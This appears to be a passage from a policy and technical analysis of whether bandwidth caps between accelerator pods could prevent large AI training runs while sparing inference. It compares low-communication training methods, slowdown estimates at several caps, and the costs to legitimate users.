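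The episode is much weaker evidence about whether a tight cap between pods would prevent large training runs, because the 2022 threshold wasn't designed to do that. In the Commerce Department's later example, 256 accelerators share 1 GB/s in the capped direction, or about 4 MB/s each. The 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s allowed each chip 300 GB/s in each direction, roughly 77,000 times as much. One A800, with 200 GB/s each way, had more link bandwidth than the 134 GB/s that a whole 72-chip pod needs to synchronise DeepSeek-R1's gradients at the normal pace. The threshold also didn't distinguish between the links inside a pod, which inference needs, and the connections between pods. NVIDIA's customers got somewhat slower links everywhere but could still connect as many chips as they liked.

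The Bureau asked for designs with a 1 GB/s boundary in the same document that removed the old threshold, so it does not seem to have taken the failure to mean that bandwidth limits in general cannot work.

### Costs to legitimate users

Scientific computing is the clearest case of legitimate work that a cap would prevent. A large weather simulation divides the atmosphere among many processors, which have to exchange conditions at the borders of their regions at every step, so it needs fast links across the whole machine. A device that only counts bytes could not distinguish its traffic from that of AI training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither scientific computing nor the research experiments that account for a significant share of AI companies' chip use.

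A government could exempt scientific supercomputers and check them in another way, such as by rerunning samples of their work. Those sites would then face the intrusive inspection that a cap is supposed to avoid. In export policy, slowing scientific supercomputers may even be part of the aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a separate control on goods for Chinese supercomputers in 2022, partly because China uses such machines to improve calculations for nuclear weapons design. But the harm from a cap would fall mainly on universities and weather services in countries that the United States has no wish to hinder.

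Fine-tuning would suffer less. It typically takes under 1% of the computation of the original training run, according to a paper that Ansari cites. The size of the model a company could fine-tune would depend mainly on the memory in a pod. By the arithmetic used earlier for Kimi K3, a pod of 72 Rubin GPUs could hold everything needed to fine-tune all of a model with about one trillion parameters. To adapt a larger model, a company would have to use a common technique that adjusts only a small part of the model and needs less memory and communication. A cap therefore spares most fine-tuning, and for the same reason it cannot stop anyone from fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes.

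A tight cap makes loading a new model inconvenient for every operator. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing exceptions for rare bursts of traffic, or having a server that the verifier trusts check the model's weights before sending them into the pod. Loading only moves data into the pod, so an exception for incoming data need not permit gradient synchronisation.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools such as web browsers and code interpreters, create a newer difficulty. If the tools run inside the pod, the files they work on have to cross the boundary. One gigabyte would take more than two hours at Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s and eight seconds at Lucid's 125 MB/s. If the tools run outside, as Lucid proposes, only the text the model reads has to enter the pod.

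But Lucid's random routing then adds computation, because a new pod has to read the whole conversation again after almost every tool call. A conversation of 200,000 tokens is only 0.8 MB of text, so sending it takes little bandwidth. But at the reading speed Lucid assumes, each rereading would occupy all 72 GPUs for almost half a second. With 300 tool calls at that length, one task would use more than two minutes of the whole rack's time on text that could have stayed in the KV cache. Sending each conversation back to the same pod would avoid most of this repeated work, but it would also weaken the randomness that Lucid relies on to obstruct training.

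A capped chip also needs buyers. Commenters on the 2022 rule warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace restricted American goods, and that manufacturers abroad would design American parts out of their products. The Bureau acknowledged that Chinese firms might benefit, but declined to narrow the rules that commenters said would lead manufacturers to drop American parts. A cap might lose fewer customers than a ban, since capped chips would still be good for inference. It would have little effect on a buyer whose work fits in a pod, but a buyer who hopes to train large models one day has a reason to choose a slower chip from a Chinese supplier if it can join a cluster of any size.

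## Would a cap slow training and spare inference?

The proposed caps range from 125 KB/s to 1 GB/s, and this range accounts for much of the disagreement about whether a cap would work. A training run designed to communicate rarely might take about a third longer under the loosest cap and two thousand times as long under the tightest. How tight the cap can be depends on how much data inference needs to send. Some useful training also fits inside a single pod, where no cap affects it.

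### Training that rarely synchronises

Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication method, in 2023. Instead of synchronising after every step, each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model alone for *H* steps, from a few dozen to several hundred. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the learners average these differences:

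Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ₀ − θₘ)

Here *M* is the number of learners, θ₀ the parameters they all started from, and θₘ the parameters of learner *m* after its *H* steps. The software updates θ₀ using Δ as if it were a gradient, then sends the result to every learner. Each exchange is still about as large as the model but happens only once every *H* steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, synchronises one fragment of the model at a time while training continues, which also lowers peak bandwidth.

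In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let the learners run at different speeds. With eight learners, their method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 Gb/s, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Those links are two to five times as fast as Lucid's 1 Gb/s cap would allow.

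*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that used much slower links. Volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They worked separately for 20 minutes (30 steps), then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so the run took only about 6% longer than it would have with instant communication. Lidin and colleagues assume connections of at most 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, so the run would have been well under Lucid's cap.

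Covenant-72B's results were respectable for its size. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1, against 65.6 for Meta's conventionally trained Llama 2 70B, although it did worse on some other tests. An earlier 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet scored 24.2, about what guessing would score on a four-choice test. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, writes that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned in 2026. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the model's training at 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and less than 1% of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.

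Synchronising less often can also make the model worse. Scher and Thiergart cite early results in which 500 steps between exchanges worked well for a model with 150 million parameters. At 1.1 billion parameters, 125 steps did slightly worse than ordinary training and 500 steps did worse still. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on links of 100–200 Mb/s, less frequent exchanges kept the chips busier but made the model worse. Long gaps may do less harm to larger models, since Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared more favourably with ordinary training as scale increased. But we can't assume that a frontier model trained with 500 steps between exchanges would be as good as one trained the ordinary way.

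### The MIRI team's experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each server had two A100 GPUs, and a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link connected the servers. When the four chips trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in the ordinary way, the servers exchanged 2–3 GB/s on average. A smaller mixture-of-experts model produced similar traffic. The training software split each model across both servers, so this traffic included parameters as well as gradients.

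Sarbakysh and Moskvin then trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s, at least 150 times the proposed limit of 1 MB/s, and the monitor easily detected them. They conclude that the mechanism still works against DiLoCo.

That conclusion is sound for an alarm but has been only partly tested for a cap. The bursts were large because the link was fast and uncapped. Whether a run can finish under a cap depends on the total amount of data it sends, and 100 GB is not very much, taking about 28 hours to send at 1 MB/s. The ordinary run seems to have lasted about an hour and a half, judging by its total traffic and average rate, so a 1 MB/s cap would have made it roughly 20 times slower. That is a serious delay, but well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and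 Thiergart aim for.

### The slowdown at each cap

The same arithmetic can be applied to a model closer to the frontier. The figures below are calculations, not measurements. They use the earlier figures for DeepSeek-R1, 1.34 TB of gradients and 10 seconds per step, and again assume that the chips wait during each exchange. If learners synchronise every *H* steps, the slowdown formula becomes

slowdown factor = 1 + *G*/(*H* × *t* × *B*).

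The last column uses the settings of Covenant-72B, which synchronised every 30 steps. Lidin and colleagues report compressing updates more than 146-fold. This works out at about a fifth of a bit per parameter, so the ratio is relative to 32-bit numbers and would be about 73 for 16-bit gradients. With this compression, an exchange for DeepSeek-R1 would be about 18 GB.

| Cap in each direction | Every step | Every 500 steps | Every 30 steps, compressed |
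|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s (Commerce Department's example) | 135 | 1.3 | 1.06 |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 1,075 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 MB/s (a busy pod's text traffic, by Lucid's estimate) | 22,000 | 46 | 11 |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 134,000 | 270 | 62 |
| 125 KB/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 1.1 million | 2,150 | 490 |

Every cap in the table would stop ordinary training. The two loosest would barely hinder low-communication training of a model this size, but the tightest would still make a two-month run last decades. Letting the chips compute while they exchange data would reduce each slowdown factor by at most 1, which matters only for the loose caps.

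The compressed column probably understates the slowdown. It assumes that a pod receives no more data than it sends, but each Covenant participant downloaded every other participant's updates. It also assumes that the method works as well at 671 billion parameters as at 72 billion. But a trainer might combine compression with longer gaps between exchanges. With 500 steps between exchanges, the slowdown would fall to a factor of about 5 at 1 MB/s and 30 at 125 KB/s, if the model still learned properly.

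Rahman rates bandwidth caps as likely ineffective against illicit distributed training, but that rating covers the internet connections of unregistered sites, not links between pods in an inspected data centre. The best test for inspected sites would be to train a model that nearly fills a pod, under several enforced caps, and measure both the model's quality and the training time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 MB/s but do not describe a training run under one.

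### Models too large for one pod

DiLoCo assumes that each learner can hold a full copy of the model. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 10.7 TB for training at 16 bytes per parameter, which just fits in the 13.5 TB of fast memory in Lucid's 72-GPU pod. Each copy of a much larger model would have to span several pods, so data would cross the capped links for every token, however rarely the copies synchronised.

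Lucid Computing estimates that its design would slow the training of a 60-trillion-parameter model at least 350-fold. It assumes a compact training format of 8 bytes per parameter, so one copy takes up 480 TB. Counting the slower memory attached to the ordinary processors in each rack, that is 16 pods' worth. Counting only the GPUs' own memory, it is 36. Each pod holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. For every token, about 32 KB must cross each boundary between pods in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Without a cap, each pod could train on 12,000 tokens per second. If *S* pods hold a copy, *b* is the number of bytes per crossing and *B* is the cap, then

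slowdown factor ≈ 12,000 × 2(*S* − 1) × *b*/*B*.

At 125 MB/s, this gives a delay factor of about 94 for 16 pods and 220 for 36. The rest of Lucid's estimate comes from random routing, which multiplies the delay by at least 16 because most messages would reach the wrong pod. Lucid also assumes that a trainer could compress the data fourfold, which reduces the lower estimate to about 370. If the routing did not obstruct training, the cap alone would give a delay factor of only about 25 after compression.

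Lucid produced this analysis with an AI research tool. The formula reproduces the analysis's numbers, and most of the assumptions favour the trainer, such as perfect overlap of communication with computation and no hardware failures. But the result depends on a particular shape of model and on random routing working as intended. It also covers only models about ten times the size of the one each pod serves. Lucid notes that the routing penalty would be much smaller for a model only twice the size of the one each pod serves.

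The effect of a slowdown also depends on how many chips are available. Lucid's example is a training run of 10²⁷ operations, which would take one uncapped pod 110 years. At a slowdown of 370, a fleet of 10,000 pods, or 720,000 GPUs, would need about four years. At a slowdown of 25, the same fleet would need just over three months. Whether the cap would deter a state with that many chips therefore depends on which slowdown it imposes.

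### How much data inference sends

At first look, the MIRI team's tests suggest that a cap could spare inference. Text requests to Llama 2 70B produced about 10 KB/s of traffic between servers. The team then compared text, images and video. At one request every two seconds, answers of about 500 words generated far less than 1 MB/s, and images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels generated about 700 KB/s. Five-second video clips produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute that the transfers were far apart.

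But traffic rises with the number of requests, and these servers handled very few. Handling two images per second instead of one every two seconds would raise traffic to 2.8 MB/s. Even if the original rate required all four A100s, 72 chips of the same speed would produce about 13 MB/s, and current chips are much faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for text on a 72-GPU pod, 1.4 MB/s, also exceeds their 1 MB/s limit. A busy modern pod would need the higher threshold that they allow operators to negotiate.

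Lucid Computing's looser cap allows for a fully loaded rack receiving 5–6 MB/s of text or 30–60 MB/s of image-heavy requests. Outgoing text would need only 1–2 MB/s, though a pod that turns documents into lists of numbers for search could send about 10 MB/s. A tighter limit on outgoing data than on incoming data could therefore obstruct training, provided the pod did not generate many images or videos.

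On these numbers, a cap high enough for inference would slow low-communication training by less than a factor of 100. A 6 MB/s cap would be just enough for Lucid's busiest text pod, but by the calculations above it would slow DeepSeek-R1's training only 46-fold with DiLoCo, or 11-fold with Covenant's settings. A 60 MB/s cap for images would slow it about fivefold with DiLoCo, or twofold with Covenant's settings. Slowing training 100-fold would mean asking operators to compress their text, accept less traffic per pod or check images in some other way. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each, which would leave far more room for text under a cap but would not help with images.

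The effect of a cap also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between servers, and their test models fitted on one or two GPUs. When a provider spreads a larger model over several servers, a limit between servers would restrict the fast links that a single copy needs. The boundary therefore has to enclose all the chips that share a copy. It also has to enclose both stages of inference, so that the KV cache does not have to cross it.

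Loading a model caused the only clear breach in the inference tests, a brief spike above 1 MB/s when the servers started. This confirms that a tight cap needs the loading exceptions its proponents already suggest.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "a big unknown" whether real production work would break their assumptions, and note that they left out common techniques such as KV caching. Operators could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many bytes cross the edge of working pods during their busiest hours, with separate figures for text, images and agents. A verifier could then base the cap on measured demand instead of a benchmark and a guess about overhead.

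### Training that needs little communication

A cap is designed not to limit training inside one pod, and a large amount of training already fits there. Open Athena, a developer of open models, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. Wojdyla calculates in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (2026) that its parameters, gradients and optimiser records take up almost 8 tebibytes (about 8.6 TB). Lucid's pod could hold that with nearly 5 TB left for intermediate results.

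One pod could also finish the training run, given enough time. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and that Open Athena plans to train it on 18 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, the run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A single pod would need 100 days at the speed Lucid assumes, but that speed is optimistic because it relies on 8-bit arithmetic and 40% of the rack's top speed. Wojdyla reports 21.5% on similar racks. At that rate, and with the 16-bit speed Rahman lists for such a rack, the run would take a little over two years.

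At either speed, a bandwidth cap is better suited to enforcing a limit on total training computation near the frontier than one well below it. Rahman discusses a 2025 proposal to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. One pod could pass that threshold in 40 days at Lucid's speed or 11 months at the slower one, without sending any gradients outside the pod. A cap could still keep the same pod far from the 10²⁷ operations in Lucid's frontier example.

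Some fine-tuning could run across several pods under a loose cap. LoRA, a common technique, trains only a small set of additional weights. If these amounted to 1% of DeepSeek-R1's parameters, each exchange would shrink from 1.34 TB to about 13 GB. Synchronising after every 10-second step would then slow training about twelvefold at 125 MB/s and 1,300-fold at 1 MB/s. A tight cap would therefore confine even this kind of fine-tuning to one pod. It is uncertain whether training so few weights could ever replace full training from scratch, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this among the questions for later work.

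Reinforcement learning is harder to assess because it combines training and inference, which a cap is supposed to separate. The answers the model generates and learns from are mostly text, which could be sent under a cap. If the work were spread across several pods, however, each pod would need the updated parameters. Sending a full set for DeepSeek-R1 would take three hours at 125 MB/s and 124 days at 125 KB/s. How much this slows learning depends on how far the copies generating answers can fall behind the latest version before their answers stop being useful.

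There is no such delay within one pod. At Lucid's assumed speed, a pod performs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, nearly three times the total that Rahman gives for DeepSeek-V3. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so a pod would do less useful computation than this, but it could still support substantial reinforcement learning on a finished model. Lucid Computing accepts this gap and leaves reinforcement learning and fine-tuning inside a pod to a later phase, in which verifiers would rerun samples of the work.

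Rahman describes pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, as the phase that needs the most computation and communication. As long as that holds, a cap obstructs the largest part of building a new model but does less to stop an operator from improving an existing one. Researchers could test this by giving one pod a leading open model and several months of reinforcement learning, then comparing the gains with those from a new model trained on a full cluster.
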